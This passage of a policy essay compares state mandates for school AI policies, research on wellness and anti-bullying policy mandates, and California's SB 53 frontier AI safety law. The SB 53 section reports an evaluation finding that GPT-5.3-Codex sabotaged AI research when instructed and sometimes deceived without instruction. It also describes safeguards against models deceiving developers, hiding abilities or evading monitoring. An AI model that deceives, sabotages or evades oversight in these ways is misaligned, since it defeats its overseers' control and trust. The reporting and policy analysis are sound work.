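Anne Arundel County seems to have run out of time. In the week of the deadline, its board was discussing a draft that directed the district to establish "expectations, conditions and limitations" for student use (Calefati, 2026, *Anne Arundel parents, teachers urge school board to restrict AI*). In mid-November, the superintendent was still holding community meetings before recommending a policy (Calefati, 2026, *Ban it or embrace it?*). The board may have passed the short draft on time and left the rules themselves for later, which the act doesn't clearly forbid. The meetings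 could also produce a better policy than a rushed vote would have.

Nobody appears to have counted how many Maryland school systems met the deadline. The act created the Maryland AI Education Collaborative, whose duties include reporting on statewide adoption of the guidance. Its first report is due on 1 December 2027, and the provisions that created it expire in May 2028, so it will probably write only one report. The collaborative did not appear to have met by September 2026, according to Conduit Street.

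### Virginia and Idaho leave the detail to state agencies

Virginia's law took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. The Code of Virginia's *Artificial intelligence system use and safety in instructional settings* requires school boards to "establish, implement, and enforce" policies consistent with state guidance. Boards must therefore apply their policies as well as adopt them, but the section sets no deadline for the guidance or the local policies.

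The legislature did specify some of what the guidance must contain. Most of it is a list of topics, such as privacy, bias and teacher training. The guidance must also ensure that any AI approved for teaching gives teachers access to transcripts of what students and the system wrote. This requirement is much firmer, and an outsider could check it by looking at the product.

A change will also be easiest to measure in Virginia, because a baseline exists. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Already in Virginia's Classrooms*, reviewed what 50 of the state's 131 school divisions had posted publicly by June 2026. The sample was the 15 largest divisions and 35 others chosen at random. Nineteen had an AI policy, 29 had none that the researchers could find, and two said one was under development. Only 2 of the 23 rural divisions had a policy. Virginia's governor had ordered statewide advisory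 guidelines on AI in January 2024, but more than two years later most of these divisions had no formal policy. Some may have had internal documents, and 27 had published informal guidelines.

Idaho's law is also open-ended by design. Lincoln's *The genie’s out of the bottle* (2026) quotes its Senate sponsor, Kevin Cook, as saying when the governor signed it, "We didn't tie down the bill." Idaho Statutes' *Policy adoption* (2026) requires each district to define appropriate and prohibited uses of generative AI and to include safeguards for privacy, security, accessibility and academic integrity, but it leaves the choice of safeguards open. The policy must also align with a state framework. Idaho Statutes' *Generative artificial intelligence in education framework* (2026) requires that framework to ensure that AI does not replace a human teacher.

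The framework that the State Board approved on 12 August adds a firmer rule that is not in those sections. Educators may not use AI to grade student work at any level, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho State Board of Education adopts new AI guidelines* (2026). This shows how a duty to align with a framework can turn a statute's list of topics into minimum content after the statute has passed. However, Idaho EdNews (2026) reports that lawmakers must approve the framework in their next session before it can take effect for the 2027–28 school year. The framework includes model policy language, which districts may well copy, as many did in Ohio.

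### Oklahoma and Florida write more of the rules themselves

The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) sets its firmest rules in the statute itself, so they bind schools regardless of local policy. AI may not be the "primary basis" for grades, discipline, placement, promotion or other high-stakes decisions. A school employee must review AI outputs before anyone uses them in teaching, feedback or assessment. These limits took effect on 1 July 2026, but school boards have until the start of the 2027–28 school year to adopt a policy.

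Both limits will be difficult to apply. A teacher who accepts an AI-suggested grade after a quick glance could say that their own judgement was the primary basis for it. Read literally, the review rule would prohibit a chatbot tutor that answers students in real time, although the act was clearly written with the expectation that students will use AI tools.

The rules for parents are easier to check. Every year, each district must give parents a written list of all the AI tools it uses. The list must include each tool's vendor and purpose, the kinds of student data collected and how far the data is shared. Parents can opt a child out of student-facing AI at any time, and the school may not penalise the child academically. A parent who learns of a tool missing from the list can identify a violation without access to the school's records.

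The requirements for the local policy are less demanding. It must identify who approves and oversees AI tools and provide for periodic review, but otherwise it mostly has to "address" subjects such as permitted uses and data protection.

Florida reverses Oklahoma's default on consent. The State Board approved a rule requiring parents to opt in before students use AI teaching tools directly (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). A child whose parent never returns the form can therefore use the tool in Oklahoma but not in Florida. Florida schools must offer those children an alternative of comparable quality without AI, so some teachers may avoid AI rather than prepare two versions of a lesson.

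WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026) dates the vote to 16 September. Districts and charter schools must add the new requirements to their internet safety policies by 1 July 2027. Among those in the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy* are:

- a public list of approved tools
- training for teachers and administrators
- records of students' interactions with AI, kept for at least 30 days
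- a report to the state on which tools schools use, how often and for how long

The rule also forbids policies that deploy AI designed to simulate friendship or meet students' emotional needs. Some other requirements are too vague to test. Districts must ensure that AI tools are "accurate" and "viewpoint neutral", but the rule gives no measure of either, and no current chatbot is always accurate.

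| State | Local policy due | Firmest requirement | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | No date in the statute | Teachers can read transcripts of students' AI use | Mostly a topic list |
| Idaho | No date in the policy section | No AI grading, if lawmakers approve the framework | Topic list, with minimum content pending |
| Maryland | 22 October 2026 | Districts use the state rubric to choose tools | Topic list, with minimum content on choosing tools |
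| Oklahoma | Before the 2027–28 school year | Limits on high-stakes decisions; yearly disclosure; opt-out | Topic list for the policy, with fixed rules in the statute |
| Florida | 1 July 2027 | Parental opt-in; public list of tools; reports to the state | Minimum content |

None of the five requires a result, such as fewer leaks of student data.

### Local policies across the country

Most American districts face no such mandate. Britten (2026), in *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education*, examined board policies, handbooks, websites and other public documents from 122 districts and schools in 38 states, and placed each on a five-level scale.

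| Level | Typical policy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encouraged | Promotes AI and gives students and staff open access | 3.3% |
| 2. Guided | Has a formal framework with approved uses and training | 27.9% |
| 3. Teacher-directed | Allows AI only when a teacher authorises it | 44.3% |
| 4. Restrictive | Limits AI tightly, often to vetted tools, and stresses penalties | 17.2% |
| 5. Prohibited | Bans AI or treats it as cheating | 7.4% |

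The sample was not random, and it mixed whole districts with single schools, so these shares do not represent the country. The scale also favours adoption. Britten, who runs an organisation called the AI and Education Studio, describes the small group of leading districts as "daring to lead" and calls prohibition "a holding pattern". Frederick County's ban would be rated level 5 even though its board debated and voted on it. Allowing only vetted tools counts towards level 4, although Florida and Maryland require districts to vet tools. The levels therefore measure how welcoming a policy is to AI, not whether it contains specific safeguards.

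Only 15.6% of the 122 policies cited state guidance, although 63% came from states that had published some. At least three-quarters of the policies in those states therefore did not cite it. But a district can borrow text without crediting it, so citation is an imperfect measure of influence. Lee and colleagues found that many Virginia documents echoed the governor's 2024 order.

Britten also writes that local policy follows once guidance becomes a legal mandate. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures comparing states with and without mandates. It appeared on 13 July 2026, two years after Tennessee's deadline and 12 days after Ohio's, so there was little experience to draw on.

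About 65% of the policies were aimed mainly at students, and only one organisation had a policy mainly for staff. Britten reports that staff posed a greater risk than students in most of the districts she was working with that year. Some staff had shared special education records with AI systems without removing identifying details, which a policy about cheating on essays would not prevent.

This focus on students may help explain why 82% of teachers had received no formal guidance on how to use AI in their jobs, according to K-12 Dive's report on a survey that Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation released in May 2026. A teacher whose school has a detailed policy on student AI use could still have received no guidance on their own use. The survey also came before the 2026 laws could have had much effect, so it is best used as a baseline for judging them.

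Virginia school divisions with an AI policy are more likely to train educators in AI, but many don't. Lee and colleagues found training in 8 of the 19 divisions with a policy and in 3 of the 29 without one. The policies may not have caused the difference, because a division with more staff and money can more easily provide both. Under the new state rules, Florida makes training part of every local policy, while Oklahoma's act doesn't require any. Maryland is preparing a course for about 120,000 school employees. Kincaid expects it to be available statewide by 30 June 2027, eight months after the deadline for school AI policies.

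## School wellness and anti-bullying policies: two older mandates with measured results

School AI policies are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but American school districts have been writing other legally required policies for much longer. Federal law has required policies on food and exercise since 2006, and state laws require policies on bullying. Researchers studying the food and exercise policies mostly read them and then asked schools what they did. Those studying bullying mostly compared what students reported under different state laws, without examining the local policies.

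### What the wellness law required

Congress created the wellness mandate in 2004, when it renewed the federal child nutrition programmes. The text, in USDA's *Section 204 of Public Law 108-265* (2004), gave every district in the school meals programmes until the start of the 2006–07 school year to establish a "local school wellness policy". (USDA is the US Department of Agriculture, which runs the programmes.) The policy had to include:

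- goals for nutrition education, physical activity and other wellness activities
- nutrition guidelines for all food available on campus during the school day
- an assurance that subsidised meals follow federal law
- a plan for measuring whether schools carry out the policy

The district also had to involve parents, students, administrators and the public in writing the policy. Most of the requirements only listed topics for the policy to cover. A district could set its goals "in a manner that the local educational agency determines is appropriate", so a goal of encouraging children to eat more fruit would have met the requirement. Only the assurance about meals had fixed content, and districts already had to follow the rules it referred to.

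Congress replaced this wording six years later. The new section, in the South Carolina Department of Education's *Healthy, Hunger-Free Kids Act of 2010* (2010), required the Secretary of Agriculture to write regulations setting a framework for local policies. USDA received 57,838 public comments on its proposal, according to the State of Maine's *Local School Wellness Policy Final Rule Summary* (2016). It finished the rule in July 2016.

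The rule mainly added accountability. Each district must name an official to ensure that schools comply. It must also periodically assess compliance and publish the results, according to USDA's *Local School Wellness Policy Implementation Under the HHFKA of 2010* (2016). State agencies check every three years, according to HealthySD, a South Dakota health website. The rule also sets some minimum content by limiting food and drink advertising in schools to products that meet federal snack standards. The policy must set standards for food that schools give away, such as cake at a class party, but the district chooses those standards.

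These requirements took effect in June 2017, according to the West Virginia Department of Education's *Local Wellness*, 13 years after Congress created the mandate. Most research on wellness policies covers the period before that date, so it mainly tests the effect of the topic list.

### Scoring a policy's wording

Researchers compare policies from many districts by scoring their wording. Schwartz, Henderson and colleagues (2012), in *Strength and Comprehensiveness of District School Wellness Policies Predict Policy Implementation*, used a checklist of 96 items that a wellness policy might cover. A policy scores 0 on an item it doesn't mention, 1 if it mentions the item in weak or vague language, and 2 if it makes a strong and specific commitment. Its comprehensiveness score reflects how many items it mentions, and its strength score reflects how many it commits to firmly. Both scores go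 up to 100.

For example, "Vending machines should include items which are healthful" scores 1. To score 2, the policy could say that every item in the machines "shall" contain no more than one serving, get no more than 35% of its calories from sugar and have no trans fat. Changing "should" to "shall" is not enough by itself, because a school could comply with "shall include healthful items" by adding one row of nuts. The limits on sugar and serving size let a parent check the rule by reading a label. Ohio's model AI policy says that a district "should specify procedures" for investigating misuse, which would probably score 1 on the same scale.

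Bridging the Gap, a research programme at the University of Illinois at Chicago, scored policies from a nationally representative sample of districts. According to Schwartz and colleagues' summary of the results, most districts addressed the required elements in their policies, but many policies were underdeveloped and lacked adequate plans for carrying them out. The average strength score rose from the low 20s in 2006–07 to the high 20s a year later and 33 in 2008–09, so even in the third year of the mandate, the average policy made firm commitments on only about a third of the items.

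A district could comply with the law and still score low, because the checklist covers far more than the law required. Haire-Joshu, Yount and colleagues used the same checklist in *The Quality of School Wellness Policies and Energy-Balance Behaviors of Adolescent Mothers* (2011) and found that statements required by federal law made up a high proportion of the items on which policies scored 2. In other words, districts used their firmest language where the law specified the content. Five districts' policies addressed none of the checklist's seven subject areas.

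Connecticut's policies averaged 38 for strength, a little above the national average, but ranged from 7 to 77. Districts with more children from low-income families wrote slightly stronger policies, though the relationship was weak. Some people had worried about the opposite, that rich districts would write the best policies and so widen the gap between rich and poor children.

### Did stronger policies change what schools did?

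After several reminders, the state education department obtained policies from all 151 Connecticut districts in the study by Schwartz and colleagues. The researchers also surveyed principals in spring 2006, before the deadline, and again in spring 2007. In each survey, 261 principals reported whether healthy practices were fully in place, partly in place, under development or absent. The average share of practices fully in place rose from 27% to 40%.

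That is a large change, but it doesn't show that the mandate caused it. Every district had the same deadline, so there was no comparison group without the mandate. The principals were also reporting on themselves, and some may have exaggerated their progress on something the law had just required.

Comparing strong and weak policies is more informative. Each extra point of policy strength was associated with a 0.18 percentage point higher share of practices fully in place in 2007, after adjusting for what the school was already doing in 2006, the obstacles its principal reported, and the district's size, income and politics. For two districts whose policies differed by a typical amount, about 13 points, the predicted gap in that share is only 2.4 percentage points. Between the weakest and strongest policies in the state, it is about 13 percentage points, as large as the average rise over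 the year.

Schwartz and colleagues' figures suggest that a strong policy was not the best predictor of later practice, although they describe it as such. A typical difference in what schools were doing in 2006 predicted a gap of about 3.5 percentage points in later practice, while policy strength on its own explained less than 3% of the variation between schools. Poor coordination and lack of resources also held schools back. In 2007, almost half of the principals said it was hard to find time to plan and coordinate the work, and about a third said nobody was clearly in charge of it.

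Even the modest link between wording and practice may have another cause. A district that cares about nutrition will probably write a firm policy and also improve its food, even if nobody looks at the policy again. *The Relationship between Written District Policies and School Practices among High-Need Districts* (Boehm, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for this explanation. In the New York districts studied, schools did more overall where written policies were stronger, but most of the links between individual rules and the corresponding practices were not statistically significant. If the wording itself changed behaviour, a firm rule on snacks should go with better snacks. Individual links are harder to detect than an overall pattern, so this evidence is not conclusive.

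State law may matter more than the wording of the local policy. *State Wellness Policy Requirement Laws Matter for District Wellness Policy Comprehensiveness* links national data on state laws, local policies and practices. In states with their own wellness policy laws, the local authorities that run school meals reported carrying out about 60% of the practices, compared with 45% in other states. Districts with more comprehensive policies also carried out more of the practices, but this did not explain the difference between the two groups of states. The states with laws may have given districts more help or supervision, or school health may already have been a higher priority there.

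### Anti-bullying laws: a comparison across states

*An Analysis of Anti-Bullying Laws in the United States* (White, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that every state has an anti-bullying law. Some states specify what a district's policy must require, while others leave the policy entirely to the district. This variation makes the laws useful for studying whether a mandate's contents matter.

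In 2011, a review for the US Department of Education scored each state's law from 0 to 2 on 16 components, for a maximum of 32. *Do Anti-Bullying Laws Reduce Youth Violence?* (Sabia and Bass, 2015) reports that Washington scored 30 and Minnesota 3. As in the wellness studies, "shall" earned a higher score than "may". The reviewers scored the state laws, not the policies districts wrote to comply with them.

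*Associations between antibullying policies and bullying in 25 states* (Hatzenbuehler, Schwab-Reese and colleagues, 2015) linked these reviews to a 2011 survey of 63,635 students in grades 9 to 12. Students in states whose laws had at least one of the components had 24% lower odds of reporting bullying than students in states whose laws had none (margin of error 15% to 32%). Their odds of reporting cyberbullying were 20% lower (margin of error 9% to 29%).

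Three provisions were consistently associated with less bullying of both kinds. MDedge's *Effective antibullying laws comply with DOE guidelines* gives the odds ratio for each. A ratio below 1 means the odds of bullying are lower where the law has that provision.

| Provision in the state law | Bullying | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|
| Districts must develop and implement a policy | 0.76 | 0.80 |
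| The law describes the behaviour it prohibits | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| The law states where it applies, such as on school grounds | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of students report bullying, the odds are 0.20 divided by 0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying this by 0.76 gives odds of 0.19, or about 16% of students, a drop of about 20%. The Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health press release *Laws in 25 States Put the Brakes on High School Bullying* therefore slightly overstates the result by describing students as 24% less likely to report bullying.

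The duty to write a local policy had the strongest association with less bullying, but this may not be evidence that content-free mandates work. The ratios for this duty are identical to those for having any component at all. This is probably because almost every state with any of the components also had this duty, so both calculations compared the same groups of states. If so, the study can't separate the effect of requiring a policy from the effect of everything else in those laws.

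Comparing states at one moment can also mislead, because a state where people take bullying seriously may both pass a law and have less bullying, even if the law does nothing. Hatzenbuehler and colleagues controlled for states' violent crime rates and past bullying rates, but could not control for every difference. The study covered tens of thousands of students but only 25 states, and because all students in a state live under the same law, a few unusual states could change the result. Hatzenbuehler said in Spokane Public Radio's *Laws To Stop Bullying Can Protect Teens, If They're Done Right* (2015) that the team also could not account for how each district carried out the law.

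### Following the laws over time

Researchers can reduce these problems by measuring the change in bullying after a state's law takes effect and subtracting the change over the same years in states whose laws did not change. Suppose bullying falls from 22% to 18% of students in a state with a new law and from 21% to 19% elsewhere. This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes two of the four percentage points to the law. It removes any fixed difference between the states, but researchers must still assume that bullying would have followed the same trend in both groups without the law.

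Sabia and Bass applied this method to student surveys from 1993 to 2013 and found that the typical law had no detectable effect on school fights, threats with weapons or the number of students who stayed home because they felt unsafe. The typical law was associated with a 3.5 to 4.5% fall in bullying, which is less than one percentage point because about 20% of students reported bullying.

Laws in the top quarter of the federal scores were associated with 7 to 8% fewer students fighting at school and 8.5 to 9.5% fewer reporting bullying. The components that seemed to matter required schools to do something specific. Firm duties to investigate reports and set out consequences were associated with less bullying. Where the law firmly required schools to keep written records of reports and let people report anonymously, 13% fewer students got into fights at school and 25% fewer reported threats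 or injuries involving weapons. Whether the state also issued a model policy made no clear difference to bullying or students' safety at school.

These results support requiring minimum content over a bare mandate, but they have weaknesses. Sabia and Bass describe the best laws as "strictly enforced", although the scores measure only the laws' wording. Their bullying data come from just three surveys, in 2009, 2011 and 2013. When they scored only the parts of each law that deal with district policies, the fall in bullying seemed to come from laws with middling scores, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of stricter laws working better.

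Strict laws can also be expensive. Minnesota's budget office estimated that adding mandatory staff training and strict reporting to the state's minimal law would cost districts about $20 million a year. Sabia and Bass roughly estimate that the reduction in youth crime from anti-bullying laws is worth about $22 million to the average state.

Later work suggests a larger benefit from the average law. *The Effect of Anti-Bullying Laws on Youth Suicides*, a conference paper, links the passage of a state law to a fall in bullying of 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points, or 10 to 13%. This is at least as large as the effect Sabia and Bass found for the strictest laws. If the estimate is right, even laws with modest requirements may have helped, and the case for detailed requirements is weaker than Sabia and Bass's study suggests.

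Rees, Sabia and Kumpas (2022), in *Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors among Teenagers*, also found less bullying and depression after states adopted laws, and a 13 to 16% lower suicide rate among girls aged 14 to 18. Churchill, Gyawali and Sabia (2024), in *Anti-Bullying Laws and Weight-Based Disparities in Suicidality*, found 6 to 19% less suicidal behaviour among overweight and obese teenagers. The suicide rate is valuable evidence because it doesn't depend on students' survey answers. But its fall is surprisingly large, given that bullying fell by about a tenth and many suicides have other causes. The laws may have reduced the most harmful bullying more than the rest, or the estimate may include the effect of something else that changed in those states.

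Survey results are hard to interpret because a law can make students more willing to report bullying. *Heterogeneous impact of anti-bullying laws on school bullying* (Ahmadiani, Valizadeh and colleagues, 2025) summarises one study that found 11 to 17% more reported victimisation under cyberbullying laws, and others that found almost no effect of anti-bullying laws on victimisation at school. The paper suggests that the increase could partly reflect the laws' aim of encouraging students to come forward.

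Researchers studied Georgia, which tightened its anti-bullying law in 2010 and again in 2015, and credited the 2015 law with a fall in bullying of 10 to 20 percentage points. That estimate is hard to accept at face value because the large fall appears only after they adjust for other factors. The share of students who reported bullying was 16% before the 2010 law took effect, 22% in the years after it, and 20% after the 2015 law. The survey also changed its bullying question in 2014 and again in 2015, and the study had no comparison state.

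### From adoption to outcome

The wellness mandate clearly got districts to write policies, with the help of reminders in Connecticut. The anti-bullying studies measure the overall effect of the laws on bullying, not how many districts adopted a policy. When they find less bullying, the law probably led at least some schools to act. But a finding of no effect doesn't show whether districts wrote weak policies or ignored good ones.

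There is also much less evidence on what local anti-bullying policies contain, because the national studies scored state laws. According to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, earlier research by Hatzenbuehler and Katherine Keyes found that gay and lesbian teenagers in Oregon attempted suicide far less often in counties whose anti-bullying rules mentioned sexual orientation. This suggests that specific wording can matter, though more accepting counties may have been more likely to adopt it.

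The gap between policy and practice is easier to see for wellness policies. In *Factors Influencing the Implementation of School Wellness Policies in the United States*, Budd, Schwarz and colleagues (2012) invited administrators at 300 high schools to take a survey, and 112 did. Of these, 82% said their school had told staff what the policy required, but only 56% said it had trained them to carry it out. Evaluation was among the parts schools were least likely to put into practice, although the 2004 act required every policy to include a plan for measuring its implementation.

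It is much less clear whether wellness policies made children healthier. Haire-Joshu and colleagues compared the weight of teenage mothers in districts whose policies differed in comprehensiveness and strength. Mothers in districts with the least comprehensive policies tended to be heavier, but the districts also differed in racial make-up, and the pattern for policy strength was not statistically significant. The study can't show that the policies caused the difference in weight. There is better evidence that anti-bullying laws had a benefit, though its size is uncertain.

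The United Kingdom has a mandate that is closer to content-free. Since the late 1990s, it has required every school to have an anti-bullying policy. The government provides guidance, but schools write the policies themselves, and both contents and implementation vary considerably. When *The persistent and pervasive impact of being bullied in childhood and adolescence* reviewed the research about two decades later, nobody had evaluated whether the requirement had reduced bullying.

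## California's SB 53: AI developers must publish and follow a safety framework they write themselves

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers of the most capable AI models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developers decide what to commit to in the framework, but they risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish or follow it. School boards, by contrast, rarely face a penalty for ignoring their own policies on AI, food or bullying.

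The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training and undergo independent audits, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53, a narrower bill, on their June 2025 report. Newsom signed it that September.

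### Who must write a framework, and about what

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

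Only large frontier developers must write a framework. A start-up that trained a very large model before selling anything would be exempt, though it would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. The act's fines also apply only to large developers, so it sets no fine for a start-up that fails to do either.

The framework deals with catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

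- using national, international and industry standards
- setting capability thresholds and testing whether models reach them
- applying mitigations based on the results
- reviewing the tests and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft or tampering
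- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure staff carry out these processes
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models

SB 53 does not set a required level of safety for any of these topics. For example, each developer chooses its own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it treats a model as dangerous. One developer could set its threshold for biological weapons at a model that helps a biology graduate copy a known virus. Another could wait until a model can guide a novice through making a new one. The second developer's safeguards would start much later, but both developers would have described their approach, as the law requires.

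SB 53 also lets developers choose their own mitigations, the measures that reduce a risk. A developer could promise to withhold a model until its filters block 99% of dangerous requests in testing, or promise only to consider additional safeguards where appropriate. The Assembly committee acknowledged this when it called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

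The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. That may overstate the problem slightly. The act defines a framework as a set of documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that a page with no protocols isn't a framework. That argument wouldn't rule out a document with weak protocols.

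### Duties beyond the document

SB 53's list of topics is similar to the one in the school wellness law. The main difference is that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply with it is itself a violation. Ohio's law on school AI policies has no equivalent.

A developer can change its framework at any time, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this rule would let a company weaken a commitment, release a model under the weaker version and publish the change a few weeks later. No official has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification.

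With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it did under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers usually do this in a system card, the technical and safety document that accompanies a model. Assessments of risks from a developer's internal use of its models stay confidential, but the developer sends a summary of them to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

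The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, so a developer that breaks a promise generally cannot legally claim to have kept it. But the act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company is more likely to qualify for this exemption if its promise was vague enough to interpret in its own favor, so vague wording weakens this duty as well.

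Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

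Employees are most likely to know when a company breaks its own framework. The act protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

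Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a skipped test probably isn't covered, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. The Assembly committee recorded that several other parts of the bill also became weaker before it passed.

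| Earlier version of SB 53 | Final act |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Fines of up to $10 million | Fines of up to $1 million |
| Framework duties above $100 million in revenue | Framework duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Whistleblower protection includes contractors | Employees only |
| Public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models | Confidential summaries to the state |

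Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that skipped the same promised test for three models might have committed one violation or three.

### Why the law may reward a vague promise

Coglianese and Lazer's worry that organisations will promise little when they have to keep their promises applies to SB 53. A developer could make a precise commitment, such as "An outside laboratory will test every new model for at least 30 days before release," or a vague one, such as "We will arrange appropriate outside testing where feasible."

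The developer estimates a 20% chance each year that a competitor's launch will lead it to release a model after only ten days of outside testing. That would clearly break the precise promise, and the dates would be fairly easy to establish, so suppose the state would prove a violation half the time. Under the vague promise, the developer could argue that ten days was appropriate, so suppose the state would prove a violation only 2% of the time. All of these numbers are invented.

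| | Precise promise | Vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rushed release in a year | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the state proves a violation | 50% | 2% |
| Fine | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected fine per year | $100,000 | $4,000 |

The expected fine is the product of the three numbers above it. The developer behaves the same way in both cases, but the precise promise costs it $96,000 a year more.

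That is a small sum for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, so the fine gives the company little reason to write vague promises or to keep the ones it makes. If another 20 days of testing would cost the developer $10 million in lost sales, releasing the model early will gain it far more than the $500,000 it can expect to pay in fines.

Raising the maximum fine would not solve this by itself. With the $10 million limit in the earlier version of the bill, the expected fine for breaking the precise promise would rise to $5 million, which would deter more violations. But the expected yearly cost of having made that promise would rise to $1 million, compared with $40,000 for the vague one, so a developer would also have more reason not to make a precise promise. Requiring minimum content avoids this problem because the developer no longer chooses the wording.

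Besides fines, a developer has customers and staff to consider. A bank or hospital may prefer an AI supplier whose promise it can check. Researchers who worry about AI risk may be more willing to work for a company that makes such a promise, and they can cite a written number when a manager wants to launch early. Suppose these advantages are worth $3 million a year to the developer.

A precise promise can also cost a developer more through damage to its reputation, because customers may leave after a proven violation. If their leaving would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year under the precise promise and $40,000 under the vague one. After fines and these losses, the precise promise is still worth $1.9 million a year, while the vague one costs $44,000. But if the advantages of precision were worth only $500,000 a year, the precise promise would cost the developer $600,000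 a year. In this example, the precise promise is better for the developer only if its advantages are worth more than about $1.06 million a year.

The right to amend a framework makes precise promises less risky for developers. A developer that expects trouble keeping a 30-day commitment can change it to ten days before it releases the model. This may encourage companies to be specific, but it also lets them weaken a promise just when it becomes hard to keep.

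### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned an unclear promise. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company had treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the system it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. This means OpenAI considered it capable of facilitating significant cyber harm.

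Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes the complaint that followed. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that the "high" rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

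OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model, explaining that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group, but accepted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

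The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

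OpenAI's system card for the model contains evidence for both sides. In simulated hacking exercises, the model succeeded in 80% of scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through long operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". This counts against OpenAI's argument that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but an improvement doesn't prove that the model had reached the level meant in the framework. Irregular, an AI security company, separately tested the model on multi-stage attacks, and it failed every challenge.

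The safeguards in dispute had a practical purpose. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when instructed to. The model also sometimes acted deceptively without being instructed to, though rarely.

To win a case, the attorney general would probably have to prove what the sentence meant and, if OpenAI's reading was reasonable, how autonomous the model was, which nobody could reliably test. The sentence resembles the vague promise in the example above, although OpenAI may not have made it vague on purpose. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

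A representative of the attorney general's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta described a programme to build his office's expertise in AI oversight, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). By early December 2026, his office did not appear to have announced any action under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, though it could be investigating privately.

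### Missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company committed to assessing each new model in these four categories and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each, with different mitigations for each tier.

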